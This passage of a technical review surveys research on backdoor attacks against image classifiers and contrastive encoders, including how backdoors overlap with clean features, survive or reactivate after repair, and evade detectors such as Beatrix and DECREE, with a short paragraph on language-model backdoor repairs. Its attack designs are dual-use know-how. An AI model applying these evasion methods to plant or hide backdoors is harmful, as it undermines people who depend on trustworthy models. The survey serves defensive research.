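Adaptive-Blend survived somewhat better than ordinary Blended under four of the seven repairs, most clearly under the sharpness-aware and natural-gradient methods, which both seek solutions where the loss is flat. But every repair reduced accuracy less on Adaptive-Blend. If removing an overlapping backdoor damages the clean task, accuracy should have fallen more on Adaptive-Blend. The comparison is only approximate, because the two rates are not identical and the models may have differed in other ways.

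A second set of results gives more support to the idea that overlap makes backdoors harder to repair. Min and colleagues increased the number of correctly labelled triggered images, which is supposed to bring triggered and clean representations closer together, and applied Feature Shift Tuning to each model.

| Backdoor | Correctly labelled triggered images | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
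| Adaptive-Patch | 150 | 96.8% → 0.3% | 94.6% → 93.6% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 300 | 61.2% → 2.2% | 94.6% → 92.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 450 | 54.2% → 5.4% | 94.5% → 91.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 150 | 83.0% → 1.4% | 94.9% → 94.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 200 | 78.4% → 0.8% | 94.3% → 92.1% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 300 | 69.0% → 1.4% | 94.1% → 92.3% |

For Adaptive-Patch, both the remaining attack success and the loss of accuracy grew steadily with the number of these images. For Adaptive-Blend, the loss grew and then shrank slightly. The extra loss was at most about two points. No clean network was put through the same repair, and the paper gives one figure per model, so part of the pattern could be noise. An attacker would also gain little from the extra images, because they weakened the backdoor far more than they protected it.

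Feature Shift Tuning also removed backdoors trained against a discriminator, a method from Tan and Shokri. Min and colleagues reimplemented it because no code was available. In six models, attack success fell to 0.7% or less. Accuracy fell by about two points in five of them and rose in the sixth. The attack itself had lowered accuracy by more than that, since these models started at 88% to 90%, compared with 94% to 95% for ordinary patch and Blended models. Min and colleagues report no repair other than Feature Shift Tuning for these models or for the variants of the two adaptive backdoors, so it is unclear whether plain fine-tuning would have failed.

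### Does overlap explain why fine-tuning fails?

The argument is that a low poisoning rate causes overlap, which in turn causes fine-tuning to fail. But the poisoning rate also changes other things, including how well the network fits its clean data.

In Min and colleagues' experiments, networks with the *BadNets* patch had a clean accuracy of 91.6% at a poisoning rate of 30%, 93.1% at 10% and 94.8% at 0.5%. At the 30% rate, a network with the image-warping backdoor WaNet had a clean accuracy of only 80.6%, which the repair raised to 90.4%. These figures are consistent with Wu and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning changes a heavily poisoned network more because the network fits clean data less well.

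The size of the updates could also explain why resetting the classifier helped. A classifier with random weights makes large errors, which cause large updates throughout the network. Those updates might remove the backdoor whether or not its representations overlapped with clean ones.

The evidence for the first link is weak, too. The plots that compare poisoning rates show only Blended, and t-SNE can merge groups that are separate in the original space. When Qi and colleagues planted a *BadNets* patch at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, activation clustering found all of the poisoned examples, so the triggered images were clearly separate from clean ones. Yet Min and colleagues could not remove a *BadNets* patch at 0.5% or 1% by retraining only the classifier or fine-tuning the whole network. The patches and networks were different, but overlap is unlikely to explain these failures, since a *BadNets*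 backdoor separated so well at an even lower rate.

For Blended, Qi and colleagues' clustering found none of the poisoned samples at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but 85% of them at 0.6%. Overlap may therefore contribute to the failure on Blended at the lowest rates, though at 1% the poisoned and clean samples probably separate in a way that t-SNE does not show.

A backdoor can survive classifier-only retraining even if triggered images form a separate cluster from the target class, so its survival is only weak evidence of overlap. The old classifier already handles clean images well, and retraining on them is likely to change its response to the trigger very little. A better test would reset the classifier and retrain it on clean images with the features frozen. If triggered images still received the target label after several random restarts, that would be stronger evidence that their features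 overlap with those of the target class.

Feature Shift Tuning works, but that doesn't show why plain fine-tuning failed. A direct test would vary the overlap while holding the poisoning rate and clean accuracy fixed, and would measure that overlap in the original space.

### Reactivating a repaired backdoor

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired networks were free of their backdoors by trying to teach the networks the same backdoors again. They fine-tuned each CIFAR-10 network for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which were triggered: five for the *BadNets* patch, one for Blended and ten for the image-specific trigger.

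The researchers used the same few triggered images to train a network that had never been backdoored, and it learned almost nothing. They kept the number of images low to ensure this, since ten *BadNets* images would have been enough to teach a clean network the backdoor. A repaired network that quickly relearns the backdoor must therefore be using something left over from the original poisoning.

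The table averages attack success after this retuning over those three backdoors. Beforehand, every repaired network had a success rate below 7%.

| Repair | Poisoned at 10% | Poisoned at 5% | Poisoned at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Tuning on real triggered images | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.6% | 79.2% | 45.4% |
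| Trigger inversion and unlearning | 92.4% | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Adversarial unlearning | 99.1% | 98.0% | 84.5% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.1% |

Feature Shift Tuning, which had looked like the most thorough repair, was among the easiest to undo. At a poisoning rate of 5%, five triggered images raised the *BadNets* backdoor's success rate from 0.8% to 100%, and one triggered image raised Blended's from 0.8% to 99.9%.

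Tuning on real triggered images gave a durable repair. The defender adds the attacker's actual trigger to 10% of the clean tuning images and keeps their correct labels, which directly trains the network to ignore the trigger. However, defenders rarely have the real trigger. They can reconstruct one through trigger inversion, but the network repaired this way easily relearned the backdoor, presumably because the reconstruction misses some of what the network had learned.

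To find out why the repairs differed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored network with those of its repaired version:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired.

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. For the network repaired with real triggers, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. For the other repairs, attack success could recover to more than 20% once the backdoored weights made up over half. These repaired networks were still too close to the backdoored network along this path, so a little retuning could restore the backdoor.

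This explanation is about distance between weights. The 2024 paper does not attribute the leftover backdoor to overlap with clean features, and it tests no backdoor designed to overlap. Its results also fit poorly with an explanation based on overlap. If low poisoning rates caused more overlap, and overlap protected what remained of the backdoor, the networks poisoned at 1% should have been the easiest to reactivate. They were the hardest to reactivate after all four of the weaker repairs. The comparison is imperfect because the image-specific backdoor was less successful at 1% to begin with, and the clean network's figures also fell slightly.

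Path-Aware Minimization tries to reach a more distant solution without the real trigger. It tunes the network on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, both with correct labels, but computes each gradient at a different point from the one it updates:

1. Take the difference between the backdoored weights and the current ones, W_d = W_backdoored − W.
2. Move a distance ρ back towards the backdoored network, to W + ρ · W_d/‖W_d‖.
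3. Compute the gradient of the classification loss there.
4. Apply that gradient to the current weights W.

The mixed network is more likely than the current one to respond to the trigger, so its gradient still contains a correction even when the current network appears repaired. After ordinary sharpness-aware tuning with the same reconstructed triggers, retuning brought attack success back above 92% for every backdoor. The step towards the backdoored network therefore seems to matter, not just the search for a flat minimum.

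Removing backdoors more thoroughly lowered accuracy somewhat. For Blended, a step size of 0.1 left clean accuracy at 94.0%, but attack success rose to 33% after retuning. With a step size of 0.9, attack success after retuning was only 0.3%, but clean accuracy fell to 92.0%. Around half of the lost accuracy seems to come from not knowing the trigger, rather than from features that the backdoor shares with the clean task. Across four backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5%, Path-Aware Minimization lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%, while tuning on real triggers lowered it only to 93.5% and was at least as hard to undo. The gap was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2% with Path-Aware Minimization and to 70.8% with real triggers.

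An attacker usually can't retune a network that someone else has deployed. Min and colleagues therefore trained a small generator to add a faint perturbation to triggered images, so that the repaired network would respond to them as its retuned copy did. This raised attack success by an average of 66 percentage points across five kinds of repaired network. The perturbation had little effect on images without the trigger. When the attacker built the perturbation for a different repair from the one the defender had used, attack success averaged 32%.

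The first version of this attack also fooled clean networks, so it was partly an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The researchers then trained the generator not to fool a network repaired with real triggers, which they used as a stand-in for a clean one. Because this training aimed for nearly the same result, the low success rate on clean networks is weaker evidence than it first appears, but the retuning results don't have this problem.

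### Other triggers for the same backdoor

The alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found in repaired networks, in work published in March 2026, came from a search that treats one image at a time. Starting from a clean image x, they adjusted its pixels within a fixed limit to maximise

J(x) = −CE(f(x), y_t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩.

The first term rewards the network for predicting the target class y_t. The second rewards a representation φ(x) that lies far along the backdoor direction d.

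The results for two published repairs on CIFAR-10 fall short of their headline figure of over 90%. One repair, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, reduced the success rate of the original triggers to between 9% and 21%, while the alternative triggers succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. The other, which uses a clean network as a teacher, left the original triggers with a success rate of 8% to 10% and the alternatives with 63% to 85%.

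They also fine-tuned networks on images with the original trigger and the correct labels, which is essentially the repair that had withstood retuning in the 2024 experiments. The original trigger's success rate mostly fell to chance, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. The two findings are compatible because retuning tests whether the network can quickly relearn one particular trigger, while the search for alternative triggers can use any pattern that leads to the target class.

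That freedom makes the result hard to interpret. A targeted adversarial attack can push many classifiers that have no backdoor towards a chosen class. Abad and colleagues checked that the original trigger has no effect on clean networks, but they did not report running the same search on a clean network. Without that figure, a success rate of 80% after repair could come mostly from the leftover backdoor or mostly from ordinary vulnerability to attack. A standard targeted attack, which made small pixel changes without using a backdoor direction, also reached 98% success on a CIFAR-10 network backdoored with the *BadNets* patch.

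The backdoor direction may not show that a pattern belongs to the backdoor, which was its purpose. It runs from the average clean image to the average triggered one, and in the last layers a triggered image looks like a member of the target class. Moving along the direction may therefore only make an image look more like that class. The more a backdoor overlaps with its target class, the less this method can distinguish the two. Abad and colleagues do not link the surviving patterns to overlap with clean features. They used ordinary backdoors with poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

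Retraining on the alternative triggers didn't help much either. In CIFAR-10 networks with the *BadNets* patch, Blended or WaNet, attack success stayed above 95% after the networks had been trained to ignore the same patterns used in the test. The result might be the same if the patterns were ordinary adversarial examples, which differ from image to image and are hard to train away in a few passes.

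### Recent repairs and the cost of hidden backdoors

Newer repairs tend to constrain how the network treats the suspected target class. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, by Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, the defender first identifies that class, for instance by trigger inversion. The defender then computes each class's prototype, which is the average activation of its clean images, and the vector from every other prototype to the target's. During fine-tuning on clean images, an extra loss discourages changes that move representations along these vectors.

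The method assumes that a trigger moves an image roughly from its own class towards the target class. It doesn't need triggered images to form a separate cluster. Hiding triggered images among the target class should if anything make the assumption more accurate, because the trigger then moves images all the way to the target class.

Amula and colleagues tested this repair on backdoors that, like Xia and colleagues' attack, hide triggered inputs by penalising their differences from clean inputs at several layers. They also tested an older repair that uses a reconstructed trigger and a contrastive loss, which pulls some representations together and pushes others apart. Each table cell lists clean accuracy before and after repair, then the remaining attack success.

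| Repair | Trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype-guided | Patch | 92.3% → 90.7%, 0.8% | 88.2% → 88.6%, 0.3% |
| Prototype-guided | Image warping | 90.0% → 88.5%, 2.4% | 85.2% → 74.6%, 0.4% |
| Contrastive | Patch | 92.3% → 89.8%, 0.0% | 88.2% → 74.1%, 1.5% |
| Contrastive | Image warping | 90.0% → 86.1%, 3.6% | 85.2% → 33.7%, 60.2% |

In three of the four comparisons, repairing the hidden backdoor lowered accuracy far more than repairing the ordinary one. The prototype-guided repair lowered it by 10.6 points for the hidden warping backdoor and 1.4 for the ordinary one. These results are much stronger evidence that removal reduces accuracy than those for Adaptive-Blend. But the same repair removed the hidden patch backdoor with no loss of accuracy, so the loss is not inevitable for backdoors hidden this way.

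It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from shared features. The hidden backdoors required a different training objective, which had already lowered accuracy by four to five points and may have made the networks easy for any fine-tuning to disrupt. A network trained with the same kind of penalty but without a backdoor would have been a useful control. A poor reconstruction of the trigger could also make the contrastive method push the wrong representations apart.

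In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues first train a copy of the network to do badly on clean images, and take the class it still favours as the suspected target. The main repair then trains the network so that every clean image from another class has an output score at least three points higher for some other class than for the suspect one, which leaves a trigger with a larger gap to overcome. Finally, they remove the classifier inputs whose weights for the suspect class changed most, and lightly fine-tune the network to restore that class's accuracy.

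Across nine traditional backdoors on CIFAR-10, Logit-Margin Repulsion reduced average attack success from 96.8% to 0.5% and accuracy from 95.6% to 95.0%. Several older repair methods had the most trouble with DFST, a backdoor that the attacker plants by optimising the network's intermediate representations. Fine-pruning left its attack success at 100%, and two other methods left it at 99.9% or more. Logit-Margin Repulsion reduced it to 0.7% but lowered accuracy by two points, a larger drop than for most of the other backdoors.

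These results do not resolve the problem of low poisoning rates. Yang and colleagues used a default rate of 10%, at which even retraining only the classifier had worked in the 2023 experiments, and they did not test Adaptive-Blend. They report that deleting classifier inputs keeps the backdoor from returning during later fine-tuning on clean data, but this is an easier test than fine-tuning with a few triggered images.

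Adaptive attacks on repairs for language models are more varied, and most do not involve overlap. The exception is in *DUP* (2025), which combines detection with unlearning. Its attacker penalizes the distance between triggered texts and clean texts of the target class at every layer. *Lethe* (2025) dilutes a backdoor by merging the model with a clean one, so its adaptive attacker subtracts a clean model in advance. *Lethe* still lowered attack success from 99.7% to 8.6%.

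The attacker in *Plato's Form* (2026) amplifies the backdoor so that some of it will survive suppression. Amplifying it by 50% reduced the model's clean accuracy on an emotion-classification task to 48.3%, so the researchers amplified it by only 20%. They also applied their repair to models without a backdoor, which lost 1.6 points of accuracy on the emotion task and 2.6 on a sentiment task.

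## Image encoders whose training itself produces the overlap

Attackers who want a backdoor to overlap with a classifier's task usually have to arrange the overlap, for example with an extra loss term. In contrastive learning, which trains image encoders (feature extractors) without labels, ordinary training may produce it. For each training image, the software makes two altered views, for instance by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The encoder learns to give both views similar representations, while another part of the training keeps the representations of different images apart. Someone else then trains a small classifier on the encoder's output, using labelled images.

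In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the attacker pastes a small patch onto training images from one category, since there are no labels to change. The hypothesis is that the encoder can match two views of an image by detecting the patch, which looks much the same in both. Since the patch appears only with that category, the encoder may come to associate the patch with the category.

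### How CTRL links a trigger to a class

Cropping often distorts or removes a patch, which weakens the attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTRL, an attack whose trigger survives cropping. CTRL strengthens selected frequencies in an image's colour channels, which adds a faint pattern that repeats across the whole image. The attacker adds this pattern to some images of the target class, at most 1% of the training data, and does not control training. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, CTRL had an attack success rate of 85.3%. A randomly placed patch reached 33.2%, and a patch in a fixed corner did no better than chance.

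Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model. Let x be a clean image of the target class, r the trigger, and x* the image with the trigger added. They assume that the two mix linearly in the latent space:

f(x*) = (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r),

where f gives the representation and α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share. They say this holds approximately for encoders that mix inputs in a roughly linear way. If a plus sign marks the second view, the similarity that training tries to increase is

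f(x*)ᵀf(x*⁺) = (1 − α)² f(x)ᵀf(x⁺) + α² f(r)ᵀf(r⁺) + α(1 − α)[f(x)ᵀf(r⁺) + f(r)ᵀf(x⁺)].

The first term trains the encoder to match the two views of the clean image, and the second trains it to match the two views of the trigger. The last term trains it to make the trigger's features resemble those of the target class. This term's weight is largest when the image and trigger contribute equally (α = 0.5).

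This argument has a gap. If f(x) and f(r) were each the same in both views, the two representations would already have a cosine similarity of 1, whatever they contained, and training would gain nothing by moving the trigger's features towards the target's. The views must differ for training to have this effect. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which one view contains the trigger and the other contains the target's own features, so matching them requires the encoder to treat the trigger and the target class alike.

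Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the overlap. Under common assumptions about contrastive encoders, the expected similarity between a triggered image from another class and a clean target-class image is at least α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε is a small number. This bound rises and then falls as α grows, and they conclude that the overlap does too. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that, but their measurements support it. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of target-class images among each triggered image's 100 nearest clean neighbours rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. Attack success also rose and fell, at slightly higher trigger strengths. The success rate of a supervised backdoor stays near 100% however strong the trigger is.

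If the trigger is too strong, it dominates the representation, and triggered images no longer resemble the target class. An attacker who targets contrastive training therefore seems to need the overlap for the backdoor to work at all, whether or not it also helps the backdoor survive repair.

### Measuring the overlap

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, planted the same kinds of trigger in supervised classifiers and contrastive encoders. They compared the two with an entanglement ratio, which differs from the neighbour count in the CTRL paper:

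1. Take equal numbers of images from every class, plus the same number of poisoned images, and treat the poisoned images as an additional class.
2. For each of a separate set of clean target-class images, find the k nearest neighbours in the latent space.
3. Compute the average share of those neighbours that belongs to each class. The share belonging to the poisoned class measures the overlap.

In an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 with MoCo, another contrastive method, the ratio was about 31% for both the poisoned images and the clean target class, so a clean target-class image was about as likely to have a poisoned neighbour as a clean one from its own class. In supervised classifiers, the ratio for poisoned images was not clearly different from that of any unrelated class.

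The attack poisons only images of the target class, such as aeroplanes with the trigger added. If the measurement used those images, some overlap with clean aeroplanes is expected. But the supervised classifiers were mostly trained on the same kind of poison, and their poisoned images stayed separate from clean ones, so the type of training matters. The ratio is weaker evidence about triggered images from other classes, which the attack has to move towards the target class.

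Li and colleagues also cut a SimCLR encoder short at several depths and trained a classifier on the output of each shortened version.

| Last layer and block kept | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

They conclude that the encoder extracts trigger features and ordinary features together. The table supports this only loosely, because two unrelated features can both develop with depth. The table also shows that the encoder had learned much of the clean task by layer 2, where the backdoor barely worked. The entanglement ratios looked similar at every depth, so a high ratio in an early layer evidently doesn't mean the trigger can already move other images into the target class.

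### Which defences failed, and whether overlap was the reason

Li and colleagues then tested defences developed for supervised backdoors. The table compares the same frequency trigger in a supervised classifier and a contrastive encoder, both trained on CIFAR-10. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training examples whose loss falls unusually fast.

| Defence | Measure | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
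| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Poison found when it isolates 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn | Triggered inputs found at 0.5% false positives | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index, where 2 is the threshold | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Fine-pruning | Neurons deleted to remove the backdoor | About 240 | Almost all |

Activation clustering also failed, since the poisoned class had a lower silhouette score than some clean ones. STRIP checks whether an input keeps its label when other images are laid over it. It caught 1.1% of triggered inputs and flagged 1% of clean ones, so it did about as well as guessing.

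The fine-pruning results are the best evidence here that overlap makes a backdoor hard to remove without losing clean accuracy. As the contrastive encoder was pruned, attack success and clean accuracy fell at about the same pace, which suggests that neurons active on clean images also carried the backdoor.

The causes of the other failures are less clear. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the network learning poisoned and clean images at different speeds, but in contrastive training the loss on both fell at about the same rate. Neural Cleanse missed both the supervised and contrastive versions of this backdoor, and Li and colleagues attribute the contrastive failure to the type of trigger and the altered views. With a patch trigger and a 2% false positive rate, SCAn found 76.7% of triggered inputs in the contrastive setting, not far below the 85.5% it found in the supervised one, even though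 patches also overlapped more with the target class in contrastive encoders.

Li and colleagues mostly offer overlap as a likely explanation for why the defences failed. They varied the strength of the trigger, which changed the overlap, but they did not test how the defences performed as the overlap changed. Their study therefore shows that overlap and failed defences occurred together, but not that overlap caused the failures.

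Despite the overlap, the encoder could evidently do the clean task almost as well without the channels that the backdoor relied on most. Fine-pruning could not pick out these channels by their activity, but channel Lipschitzness-based pruning apparently did so using only the weights and no data. It calculates an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input, then deletes channels whose limit is far above the layer's average. This lowered attack success to 14.3% and left clean accuracy at 80.4%. A comparable encoder without the repair had 98.3% attack success and 82.1% clean accuracy. The cut-off was harder to set than for the supervised backdoor, because only a narrow range of values worked.

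Fine-tuning was less effective but showed no loss of clean accuracy. In the earlier CTRL tests, training only the new classifier gave an attack success rate of 86.3% and a clean accuracy of 81.1%. Training the encoder as well lowered attack success to 71.7% and raised clean accuracy to 84.5%.

### Whether the trigger stays with the target class

Sun and colleagues dispute that contrastive training reliably brings the trigger and the target class together. Training also pushes apart the representations of different images, including those of different poisoned images, and they argue that this can break the association created by matching the views. They compared the average representation of triggered images with that of the target class throughout training, and neither CTRL nor the older patch attack produced a high similarity.

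Published success rates for CTRL vary widely. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) reports one of the highest and one of the lowest. All the figures in the table are for SimCLR encoders except the near-chance result, which that paper reports for ImageNet-100 as a whole.

| Attack and source | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
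| CTRL, Li and colleagues | 85.3% | 68.8% | 20.4% |
| CTRL, Sun and colleagues | 32.2% | 53.5% | 46.6% |
| CTRL, *Repurposing and Evaluating* | 97.9% | – | Near chance |
| Optimised trigger, Sun and colleagues | 91.3% | 90.4% | 96.5% |

Sun and colleagues measured a much lower success rate for CTRL than the original paper did on CIFAR-10 but a higher one on ImageNet-100, so CTRL does not always fail when others reproduce it. Their CIFAR-10 encoders were also more accurate, at about 90% compared with 80%, so the training must have differed. On ImageNet-100, adding blurring to the altered views was enough to cut CTRL's success rate from 35.6% to 1.0%. Contrastive training can therefore produce the overlap, but not under all conditions.

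Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore crops and colour changes, so if a trigger overlaps with these changes, the encoder may learn to ignore it too. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) includes a loss term intended to keep triggered images distinct from images with only ordinary alterations.

Sun and colleagues' own attack optimises the trigger for contrastive training. It alternates between two steps:

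1. Train a stand-in encoder on data that includes triggered images of the target class.
2. Adjust the program that generates the trigger so that the stand-in gives triggered images and target-class images more similar representations.

The trigger therefore has to keep working as the encoder changes. It varies from image to image and can contain features of the target class, such as tentacle-like patterns when the target is a nautilus.

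This backdoor was harder to remove. Data-free pruning, which had worked on the frequency trigger, lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 85.1% but attack success only from 90.3% to 87.6%. Adversarial unlearning lowered attack success to 56.9% and accuracy to 80.3%. Distillation on clean data barely affected accuracy but left attack success at 81.1%.

These losses are consistent with removal doing more damage when the overlap is stronger. However, Sun and colleagues do not report applying the same repairs to a clean encoder, so the repairs themselves may have caused most of the damage. Pruning may also have needed a different cut-off, since the useful range was narrow in the earlier study.

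### Triggered images that bunch together

Triggered images can lie among those of the target class and still be identified because they are too similar to one another. Li and colleagues found this in a SimCLR encoder. On a scale where 0 was the shortest average distance, the average distance was 0 between triggered images and at least 0.56 between images within each clean class. The entanglement ratio counts only the neighbours of clean images, so it cannot distinguish triggered images spread throughout the target class from a dense group inside it.

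Li and colleagues used the bunching to filter the training data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, one density-based clustering algorithm found 99.6% of the poison without flagging any clean images, though it took an hour and a half. A faster algorithm took about ten seconds and found 96.6%, but it discarded 10.2% of the clean images. After retraining on what was left, attack success was 13.3% and clean accuracy was 80.1%. With stricter settings, the faster algorithm missed about a fifth of the poison, which was enough for the attack to succeed 43.8% of the time.

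In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues found that the representations of triggered images cluster tightly in attacks that control the encoder's training. One such attack, BadEncoder, trains the encoder to give triggered images almost the same representation as a few reference pictures of the target class. Triggered images then had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.27 for clean images, and lay far outside the clean data as a whole.

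Two detectors use these patterns. Beatrix looks for inputs with unusual representations, and it told triggered images from clean ones with about 97% accuracy. DECREE, a form of trigger inversion for encoders, searches for a small change that gives many images nearly the same representation. It identified all ten encoders with a BadEncoder backdoor and raised no false alarms on ten clean ones.

Blending triggered images into the clean data can fool Beatrix without fooling DECREE. Tao and colleagues took a discriminator-based attack like Tan and Shokri's and adapted it to encoders. Beatrix did no better than chance against it, but the triggered images still had a similarity of 0.98 to one another, and DECREE found all ten backdoored encoders.

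Their own attack, DRUPE, therefore adds several terms to the training loss. One makes the distribution of triggered representations resemble the clean one. Another pushes triggered images apart, and a third pulls each towards the nearest of many altered copies of the reference pictures. Average similarity among triggered images dropped to 0.39, compared with 0.31 for clean images. Beatrix was again close to chance, and DECREE detected none of the ten backdoored encoders. Average attack success was 97.7%, compared with 99.0% for BadEncoder, and clean accuracy was less than one percentage point lower.

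DRUPE evaded both detectors but was much less resistant to fine-tuning. When a user trained the encoder together with the new classifier, attack success fell from 96.7% to 48.6% and clean accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.2%. Tao and colleagues note that users of very large encoders often lack the resources to train the whole model. They do not report the same test on BadEncoder, so it is unclear whether spreading out the triggered images made the backdoor more fragile.

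### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Attackers have kept improving their triggers. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports an attack that is hard to find with either supervised or self-supervised detectors. A defence designed specifically against this attack removed its effect by stopping the trigger and the target class from appearing together during training.

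Some newer detectors compare what an image shows with what its representation encodes. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, do this by turning representations back into pictures:

1. Fine-tune an existing image generator to produce pictures from the suspect encoder's representations.
2. Encode the input image and generate a picture from the result.
3. Compare the original with the generated picture using a separate, trusted encoder, and flag the input if they are too different.

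If the target class is "banana", a triggered photograph of a dog has a representation close to that of a banana, so the generator produces something like a banana, which looks nothing like the original. This mismatch grows as the dog's representation gets closer to those of bananas, so overlap with the target class should make triggered images easier for this detector to catch.

DEFUSE scored 0.84 for CTRL, 0.88 for Sun and colleagues' optimised trigger and 0.81 for DRUPE. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, and the results suggest that chance was about 0.5. The best of the rival detectors scored 0.60, 0.72 and 0.79 on the same attacks. A rival that uses the density of representations scored only 0.47 for CTRL. Density filtering was near-perfect in the 2023 study, but the encoders, images and density measures were different. Tightly bunched representations may not be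 a reliable sign of CTRL in every encoder.

DEFUSE still makes many errors. At its default threshold, it flagged 75.5% of CTRL's triggered images, and 77% of the images it flagged had the trigger. If half the test images had the trigger, it must have flagged more than a fifth of the clean ones.

DEFUSE also did badly in a harder test, where only 1% of the data was poisoned and each defence could discard at most 10%. Almost all the defences failed, and DEFUSE succeeded only against an attack on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. In that attack, the attacker gives triggered images the target's caption. DEFUSE may have failed against CTRL because CTRL's poisoned training images show the target class, so a picture generated from one should match the original. A mismatch appears only when someone adds the trigger to an image of something else.

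Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, directly compare a suspect encoder's representation of an image with those of two trusted encoders. They rely on evidence that large, separately trained encoders come to represent images in similar ways. A small network trained on clean images measures how well the representations agree. Another version of the method uses the trusted representations to correct the suspect one.

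Across seven attacks, including CTRL, the optimised trigger and DRUPE, this correction lowered average attack success from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and clean accuracy rose slightly to 77.5%. In a separate test with four reference encoders, the researchers assumed that an attacker had also backdoored some of them. When only one was backdoored, attack success stayed at zero for three of the four encoders but rose to 25.7% for the other. Backdooring that encoder and one particular other raised attack success to 70.3%.

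The correction changes the encoder's output but leaves the backdoor in its weights, so we can't use the correction's small effect on clean accuracy to estimate how much removing the backdoor would reduce it. The user also has to run the trusted encoders on every image, and could presumably build the classifier on one of them instead.

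## Finding an overlapping backdoor through weights, triggers and shared directions

A backdoored network's weights have to turn the trigger into the target label, however well the attacker blends triggered inputs into the clean ones. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether backdoors hidden in images or representations can still be detected in the weights. They examined 12 attacks and 17 defences, and report results for all 12 attacks against the nine defences that repair the network. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one of those nine.

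### Three hidden backdoors under nine repairs

Three of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend, SSDT and DFST, are designed to make triggered and clean representations similar. SSDT affects only images from chosen classes, varies its trigger from image to image, and adds terms to the training loss that make triggered and clean inputs harder to distinguish. DFST changes the style of the whole image and keeps the network from relying on simple trigger features. The table gives attack success in per cent, with ordinary Blend for comparison.

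| Repair | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | SSDT | DFST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.7 | 90.3 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 95.5 | 0.8 | 93.8 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.3 | 67.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Lipschitz pruning | 0.5 | 99.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Reconstructive pruning | 58.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.6 | 98.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 1.7 | 22.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
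| Adversarial unlearning | 8.8 | 37.3 | 3.1 | 19.1 |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 100 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Trigger inversion and unlearning | 100 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 22.3 |

SSDT and DFST were easier to remove than ordinary Blend. Plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated both but had little effect on Blend. DRUPE, the encoder backdoor that evaded two detectors, was also vulnerable to fine-tuning. The attacker controlled training in all three cases, and using that control to hide triggered inputs evidently doesn't protect a backdoor from repair.

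Adaptive-Blend survived pruning better than Blend did (an average of 66% against 40%) but survived fine-tuning less well (33% against 62%). Pruning also lowered clean accuracy more, by an average of 5.3 points compared with 1.5 for Blend. Most of that loss comes from reconstructive pruning, which removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. Feature Shift Tuning removed it just as thoroughly and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so the 14-point loss reflects the repair method more than the backdoor.

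This comparison has two weaknesses. Blend used random noise as its trigger, while Adaptive-Blend used a cartoon picture. The researchers poisoned 5% of the training data, well above the rates at which Adaptive-Blend stays hidden, so the version in this table may not have overlapped much with clean images.

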